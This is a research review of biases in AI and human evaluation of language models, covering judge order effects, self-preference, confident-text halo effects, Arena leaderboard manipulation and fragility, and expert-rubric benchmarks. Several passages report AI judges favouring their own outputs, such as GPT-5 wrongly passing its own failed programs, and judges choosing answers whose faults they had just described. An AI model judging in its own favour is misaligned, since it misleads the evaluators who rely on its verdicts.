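The order of the criteria also affects the scores when a judge scores several at once. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale for most judges, and by as much as 0.80 for Qwen3.5-9B on summaries. Asking about each criterion separately avoids this problem.

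Xu and colleagues also ranked four answers to each prompt, once by scores averaged over the ten option orders and once by scores from the usual order. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Bias can't explain all of these changes, since even the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B changed its top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts. Many of the changes may be ties being broken, because averaging over different orders gives finer scores than repeating the same order.

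Averaging over several orders made the scores agree better with human ratings in 8 of 12 tests, raising the correlation by at most 0.08. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave.

Self-preference is harder to remove, because shuffling texts doesn't change who wrote them. The bias that Pombal and colleagues found on yes-or-no criteria was largest for GPT-5 on programming problems. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed test when the program was its own as when an unrelated model had written it. Such errors were rare, though, and GPT-5's verdicts were right 97% of the time. GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot, but that doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. When the researchers grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, the ratio still ranged from 7 to 15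 in the three hardest groups.

The effect on a ranking is easier to see on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 yes-or-no criteria, many of them subjective. Because the criteria have no checkable answers, the researchers used the majority verdict of five AI judges as the standard. After allowing for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave its own answers 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave its own 10.9. But the two Llama judges were less likely to wrongly favour their own answers than those of unrelated models. Bias towards a judge's own answers was stronger for criteria that describe faults, and for topics such as communication, than for criteria about accuracy. On IFEval, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias without eliminating it.

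### How confident text misleads people

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, studied how people judge text from now-obsolete models. One group of crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked each of ten kinds of error as present or absent. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and that factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request lowered it much less.

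A rubric with a separate question about facts might seem to solve this. To test that, the researchers told the models to answer cautiously, assertively or with no special tone, then compared the crowdworkers' factual-error marks with their own careful checks:

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
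| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones for accuracy in the opposite order from the researchers. They marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found errors in about a quarter of them. The researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers per tone, so the difference between error rates of 20.3% and 24.6% could be chance. The crowdworkers' underreporting is much too large to be chance. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones.

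The crowdworkers saw two answers at once but judged each one separately, so forced choice wasn't the cause. Their instructions also told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. Hosking and colleagues suspect a halo effect from first impressions. In a related test, crowdworkers marked answers shown beneath the wrong question as less factual, although the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the question.

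Newer evidence suggests that people still make these mistakes. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes three rounds in which people evaluated AI answers. They treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible, and they missed factual errors. They also reduced detailed criteria to a few general impressions. Simplifying the task did not prevent these mistakes.

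Human and AI judges can both reward errors that are stated confidently or well referenced. The AI judge will then agree well with the human labels, and the evaluator may take that agreement as a sign of accuracy.

### How well do the remedies work?

Telling the judge to ignore the irrelevant feature is the simplest remedy, but it seems to do little. The judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study were told to ignore length and be objective. When Xu and colleagues told judges to ignore the order of the score options, the strength of their position preferences fell by only 1%. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced that strength by about a third.

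Soumik showed each pair in both orders and declared a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. On 400 MT-Bench pairs, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human labels by 4.7 percentage points, although the gain was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The extra ties may have helped more than any reduction in position bias, because the human labels include ties too and none of the five judges favoured either position by more than 4 points when the two texts were identical. However, identical texts are an easy test, and Anand found a first-position advantage of 8.6 points between different systems' answers.

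Swapping the order of the texts can't correct for tone, length or formatting, because those features stay with the text in either position. Soumik got larger gains by combining swapping with step-by-step reasoning and a five-criterion rubric. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were smaller and not significant. Higher agreement with people doesn't prove that the judges became less susceptible to features that people also like.

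Letting the judge declare a tie isn't enough if it seldom does so. The judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study called only 2% to 7% of the matched pairs ties. Counting a pair as a tie when the judge's choice changes with the order of the texts catches some close pairs, but not those in which the judge prefers the confident text in both orders.

**Correcting for length.** Analysts can add a term for length to the Bradley–Terry model:

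log-odds that A beats B = (A's score − B's score) + c × (A's length − B's length).

They estimate c from the data along with the scores, then rank the systems by the scores alone, as if all the texts were equally long. Such a correction can change the conclusion. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, it erased the whole gain from training on human-written criteria. The method assumes that length has no value of its own. If longer answers win because they are more complete, as in Soumik's cut-off pairs, the correction removes credit for completeness. Some public leaderboards make a similar correction for style.

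Jeong and colleagues had the judge write an assessment of each answer by itself, then choose between the two answers with both assessments in view. This raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o mini and from 77.7% to 80.9% for GPT-4, but only from 85.9% to 86.2% for GPT-4o. On ordinary pairs, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 each lost about 3 percentage points. When GPT-4o mini wrote the separate assessments with both answers already visible, its accuracy on adversarial pairs was only 68.7%, so the gain came from reading each answer alone.

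However, a judge can identify the worse answer's faults and still choose that answer. Jeong and colleagues examined 100 wrong choices for which the judge had explained its reasoning. In 64 of them, the explanation correctly described the chosen answer's weaknesses.

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed most factual errors, even when asked about them in a separate question. Adding a factual criterion to a rubric therefore catches few errors unless someone verifies the claims. Evaluators can give this task to a different person, or to software where the facts allow it, and record the result before anyone gives an overall verdict. They can also automatically fail any text with a serious error, so that an attractive style can't compensate for it.

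## What goes wrong in public rankings of AI systems?

Public rankings apply both methods on a far larger scale than the experiments do, and developers have a commercial interest in the results. The best-known ranking by votes started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. HealthBench, on medicine, and PRBench, on law and finance, are large public benchmarks that score answers against rubrics written by experts.

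### How votes become ranks

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed systems, and votes for one, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names. Arena doesn't count votes when visitors chose the systems by name. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes the prompts in these chats as longer and harder, with more coding.

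The visitors' questions determine what the ranking measures, and those questions change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 33,000 published conversations in which dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. It also reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If more visitors write in Russian, a system that is good at Russian can rise in the ranking without improving.

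The operator filters the votes before fitting the scores. For the most frequently repeated prompts, it keeps only a sample of the votes, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also drops conversations in which a visitor tries to find out which system is answering, and since September 2025 it has excluded voters whose choices look arbitrary.

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows new and leading systems to appear more often than others. When Arena fits the scores, it gives less weight to votes on pairs that are compared often. This reweighting doesn't correct for pairs that were never compared, or for old votes on kinds of prompt that visitors no longer send. Arena therefore goes too far in claiming that it keeps the scores unbiased however the pairs are sampled.

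Arena uses the scores' confidence intervals to calculate a range of possible ranks for each system. A system's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of systems whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst is 1 plus the number of other systems whose interval reaches above the bottom of its own. Suppose A has 1,500 points, B has 1,495 and C has 1,480, each plus or minus 6. A and B could each be first or second, and C is third. These ranges cover only the noise in the votes, not any bias that voters share, which would move a whole interval without widening it.

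### Adjusting for style

Visitors may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly formatted. To adjust for this, analysts extend the length correction described earlier by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model for each feature of style, such as length, headings, lists and bold type. The model can separate the effect of style from the systems' scores because style varies from prompt to prompt. If X beats Y 70% of the time when X's answer is much longer but only 50% when the answers are equally long, the length term accounts for the extra wins, and X and Y get equal scores.

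Adjusting for style changes the scores of systems with an unusual style the most. Suppose X writes 200 words more than Y on average and leads by 0.5 before the adjustment. If the fitted effect of length is 0.3 per 100 words, the adjustment takes away 0.6, and Y leads by 0.1. Whether Y should lead depends on why voters prefer longer answers. If two-thirds of the effect comes from useful extra content and the rest from length itself, the adjustment should have removed only 0.2, and X should lead by 0.3. Fitting the votes can't distinguish this case from one where the whole effect comes from length itself, because the votes are the same in both. Having people vote on padded and unpadded versions of the same answers would measure the effect of length alone.

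Adjusting for style can also remove too little. The effects of confident tone and flattery stay in the scores unless the analyst finds a way to measure them. LMArena listed tone and emotional resonance, alongside formatting and helpfulness, among the components of preference it was trying to separate. In August 2025, LMArena noticed that style affected votes differently in search and ordinary chat, and made the unadjusted ranking the default for search.

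Some added terms carry less risk. In the converted chats, voters favoured the answer on the left and systems from the company whose system had written the earlier turns. Arena added a term to correct for each preference in May 2026. If the site assigns sides at random, position is unrelated to quality, so correcting for it can't penalise a system for being better. Correcting for length is riskier because length depends on the system and partly reflects what the question needs. A lead is therefore safer to trust if it appears both with and without the style adjustment.

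### Testing many versions and publishing one

Singh and colleagues examined records of about 2 million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many versions can publish the best score and withhold the rest. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own systems in the ranking.

If all the versions are equally good, luck pushes the highest score above the true score. The average excess is the standard error of a single score times a factor that grows with the number of versions: about 0.56 for 2 versions, 1.54 for 10, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. With 3,000 votes, the standard error is roughly 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high on average. Arena, in its reply to the paper, put the excess in that case at about 11 points.

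Singh and colleagues' simulation gave a bonus of about 50 points for only 20 versions. (A summary in the same paper gives 100 points for 10.) Most of the difference from Arena's estimate comes from how much the simulation assumes the versions' scores vary. A 50-point bonus implies that they typically vary by about 27 points, and Arena objects that this spread was arbitrary. Scores could vary that much if the versions really differ, but then part of the gain is real, in the sense that the developer has found the version that voters like best.

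Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site by entering two copies of the same Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other systems in between. Arena replies that the two confidence intervals overlap. If the published margins are 95% intervals, the gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it looks like ordinary noise. But a developer free to publish either score would have gained four places by choosing the higher one. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, with nine systems in between.

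The two sides also disagree about whether the practice was secret. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, had published rules for anonymous testing of unreleased systems. But in its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers may test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

Votes collected after a system's release reduce the role of luck in its score, and since September 2025 Arena has labelled a score "preliminary" until the system has enough of them. But if the earlier votes still count toward the score, part of the lucky bonus remains. A 12-point bonus from 1,000 votes would still add 3 points after another 3,000. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time, but the April 2026 policy does neither.

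More votes don't help if a developer enters a version built to please voters and releases a different one. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's operator as saying that Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The operator then added the public version to the site. Arena now requires developers to confirm that any system listed before its release is identical to the version they release.

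### Unequal sampling

Systems that appear more often get more precise scores, and their developers see more of the prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. Systems from these companies appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while those from the startup Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best systems more often to give visitors a better experience.

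The two sides' estimates of the share of data that went to open systems nearly agree when they count the same kinds of systems. Singh and colleagues put the share at about 9%, counting only fully open-source systems. Arena responded with a figure of 40.9%, which also includes systems that have downloadable weights but aren't fully open-source. Adding those systems to Singh and colleagues' figure raises it to 38.6%.

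To find out what the data are worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site with an AI judge, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
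| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues see a risk that developers are fitting their systems to the site instead of improving them in general. Arena replies that ArenaHard involves no human votes. The gain on ArenaHard is large enough to suggest that access to the data is a real advantage, but the flat MMLU scores don't prove that the gain reflects no real improvement, because answering users' open questions well is a different skill from passing a multiple-choice test.

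Retiring systems can also change the ranking of those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 systems had almost stopped appearing, although the official list of retired systems named only 47. They then simulated four systems and two kinds of task, with the mix of tasks changing halfway through. Retiring one system at that point changed the final ranking. Because they invented the win rates, the simulation shows that this can happen but not how often. Arena now keeps a public list of the systems it retires.

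### How few votes decide first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two systems, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, one of the leaders had lost to systems ranked 43rd and 45th.

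As in Elo, upsets move a score more than expected results do. If a system has a 95% chance of winning, a loss changes its score 19 times as much as a win. Suppose the system has 3,000 votes and p(1 − p), the information in each vote, averages 0.2. Removing one such loss raises its score by about 0.95/600, or 0.0016, which is 0.3 points on Arena's scale. Removing two adds about half a point. The top two systems were probably tied to within a point, so there was never good reason to call either one the winner.

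Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to reversing and adding votes. On the same number of Arena votes, reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader, while random changes barely affected the ranking. Raising the challenger's whole confidence interval above that of the system it overtook required about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

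This fragility also appears in sports rankings and in rankings based on AI judges. Huang and colleagues changed the top basketball team by removing 17 of 109,892 games, and changed the leader in a set of 49,938 AI-judged comparisons by removing nine. In the human votes on MT-Bench, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 to change the leader. They suggest that expert judges and carefully designed questions made MT-Bench more robust. But MT-Bench compared only six systems, so the gap at the top may have been wider, and they also found that robustness depends on that gap.

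The removal test is therefore a good reason to ignore very small leads, but not to dismiss the whole ranking. The results for added and reversed votes are more worrying, because someone who can cast a few well-chosen votes could decide which of two nearly tied systems ranks higher.

Larger score gaps seem to be repeatable. Arena trained a model on past votes and used it to predict the scores of new systems. The predicted ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, and the model picked the higher-scoring of two systems more than 90% of the time when their scores differed by over 10 points. Arena treats gaps of less than 5 points as indistinguishable. Arena ran this test itself, but the result is still fairly strong evidence that the rankings are reliable. It is weak evidence that they are valid, because a model that predicts votes this well also learns whatever biases the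 voters have.

Even a perfectly repeatable ranking may serve some users badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) simulated users whose tastes followed the rankings in each of Arena's 20 largest prompt categories. When users within each category had similar tastes, the top four and the top five systems by Bradley–Terry score both failed the study's stability test, which checks whether a shortlist represents groups with different preferences.

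### Voters became harsher but kept their order

A vote of "both are bad" is an absolute judgment within a comparative system, so Arena's records allow a rare test of how stable each kind of judgment is over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of systems that never changed. "Both are bad" averaged 17.1% of votes, and for the same pair its share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet when voters chose a winner in 2024, the stronger system's share of wins stayed flat.

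New visitors don't explain the whole change, because votes from the same network address also became harsher. Measured changes in the language and difficulty of prompts don't fully explain it either. The records contain no text, so subtler changes in what people asked could still have contributed. Chen and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people raised their standards as newer systems improved.

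Rising voter standards can distort the scores even if preferences stay the same. Suppose that in 100 votes between two systems, one wins 60, loses 20, and gets 20 votes of "both are bad". If the fit counts each "both are bad" vote as half a win for each system, the first system has 70% of the points and leads by 147 on Arena's scale. If "both are bad" votes rise to 30 of the 100 and the rest still split 3 to 1, its share falls to 67.5% and its lead to 127.

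Drift is a bigger problem for evaluators who average absolute scores, because a system scored in August will look worse than an equally good one scored in January. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using unchanged systems as a reference. They subtracted each month's change on other systems' pairs, which cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

### Who writes the rubrics?

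HealthBench consists of 5,000 medical conversations. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped develop it. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria from 182 lawyers and finance professionals.

For each PRBench task, one professional wrote the question and 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, and a second reviewed and edited them. The writer placed each criterion on a six-step scale from "critically important" to "critically detrimental" and then chose a weight within that step. Essential points get 8 to 10 and optional extras get 1 to 3, so three extras can outweigh one essential point. Errors that make an answer invalid or harmful get negative weights as low as −10.

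An independent expert checked the finished rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. This test is easier than it sounds, because the expert only had to accept or reject criteria already on the list. Another expert writing rubrics from scratch might have chosen different criteria or weighted the same ones differently.

Experts agreed less about whether answers met the criteria. When two of them graded answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks, their Cohen's kappa was 0.589. The AI judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, had an average kappa of 0.603 with the two experts, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

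That doesn't rule out a bias towards particular systems. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro took the top places, and both come from the same company as the judge, o4-mini. Earlier tests on HealthBench found that AI judges often favour their own answers, so it would be worth checking whether o4-mini wrongly passed more of GPT-5's answers than of Claude's, which a single kappa for both systems can't show.

### What a total score hides

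Two systems with similar totals can have very different strengths. On advanced corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.16. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did very well at following instructions but wasn't among the top four overall. The medical survey reports that on HealthBench, worst-case performance was a third lower and systems were unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. Patients might reasonably care more about those cases than about the average.

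A total also depends on how the evaluator set up the system. Akyürek and colleagues ran five systems on the harder legal tasks with and without web search:

| System | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.377 | 0.383 |
| o3 | 0.352 | 0.398 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.325 | 0.374 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.297 | 0.255 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.294 | 0.281 |

Search moved o3 from second place to first and put Claude ahead of Gemini. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise.

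The total score also doesn't account for length. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, but on PRBench, three systems wrote nearly twice as much as the best-scoring ones and still scored lower. On the finance tasks, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as several systems that wrote much longer answers, although a busy client might well prefer its shorter ones.

### Do experts prefer the answers with more points?

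PRBench's checks show that experts accept most of the criteria and agree moderately on the verdicts. Neither check tests whether experts prefer the answer with the higher total, and two legal studies described earlier suggest that they might not. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers' rubric scores matched the built-in quality order much less closely than their choices did. In the Polish study, examiners failed legal judgments that an AI judge had scored highly on the examiners' own criteria.

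Neither study followed a system as its developers raised its rubric score. Rezaei and colleagues came closer by training a model on human-written criteria, but the model's gain disappeared after the length correction. Because they used a public benchmark with an AI judge, the result is only indirect evidence about expert judgments.

### When votes and rubrics rank systems differently

A system may rank high by votes and low by rubric for reasons other than the format of the judgments. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) had AI judges rank systems by comparing each with a single baseline, and repeated this with different baselines. For twelve of the baselines, the rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.96 with the AI-judged ranking from all pairs, but only 0.43 to 0.54 with Arena's human ranking. At a tau of 0.5, two rankings order a quarter of all pairs differently.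 The AI and human rankings both came from comparisons, so their disagreement must have other causes, such as the judges and the prompts.

PRBench and Arena differ in those respects and in method, but some of the differences are easy to remove. Since November 2025, Arena has published separate rankings for eight occupational fields, including law and government, medicine, and business and finance. An evaluator could compare PRBench's legal scores with Arena's legal ranking, using the same systems with the same reasoning settings. Running the comparison with and without Arena's style adjustment would indicate how much length and formatting contribute.

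The remaining disagreement would largely reflect whether voters or experts set the standard. Voters can easily see whether an answer followed their instructions, but few can tell whether it applied the right tax rule. A system like Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was better at following instructions than at the rest of PRBench, might therefore do better with voters than on the rubric. In such a case, the experts' criteria are the better guide for choosing a system for legal work. But if the two systems' possible ranks on Arena overlap, noise alone may explain the disagreement.
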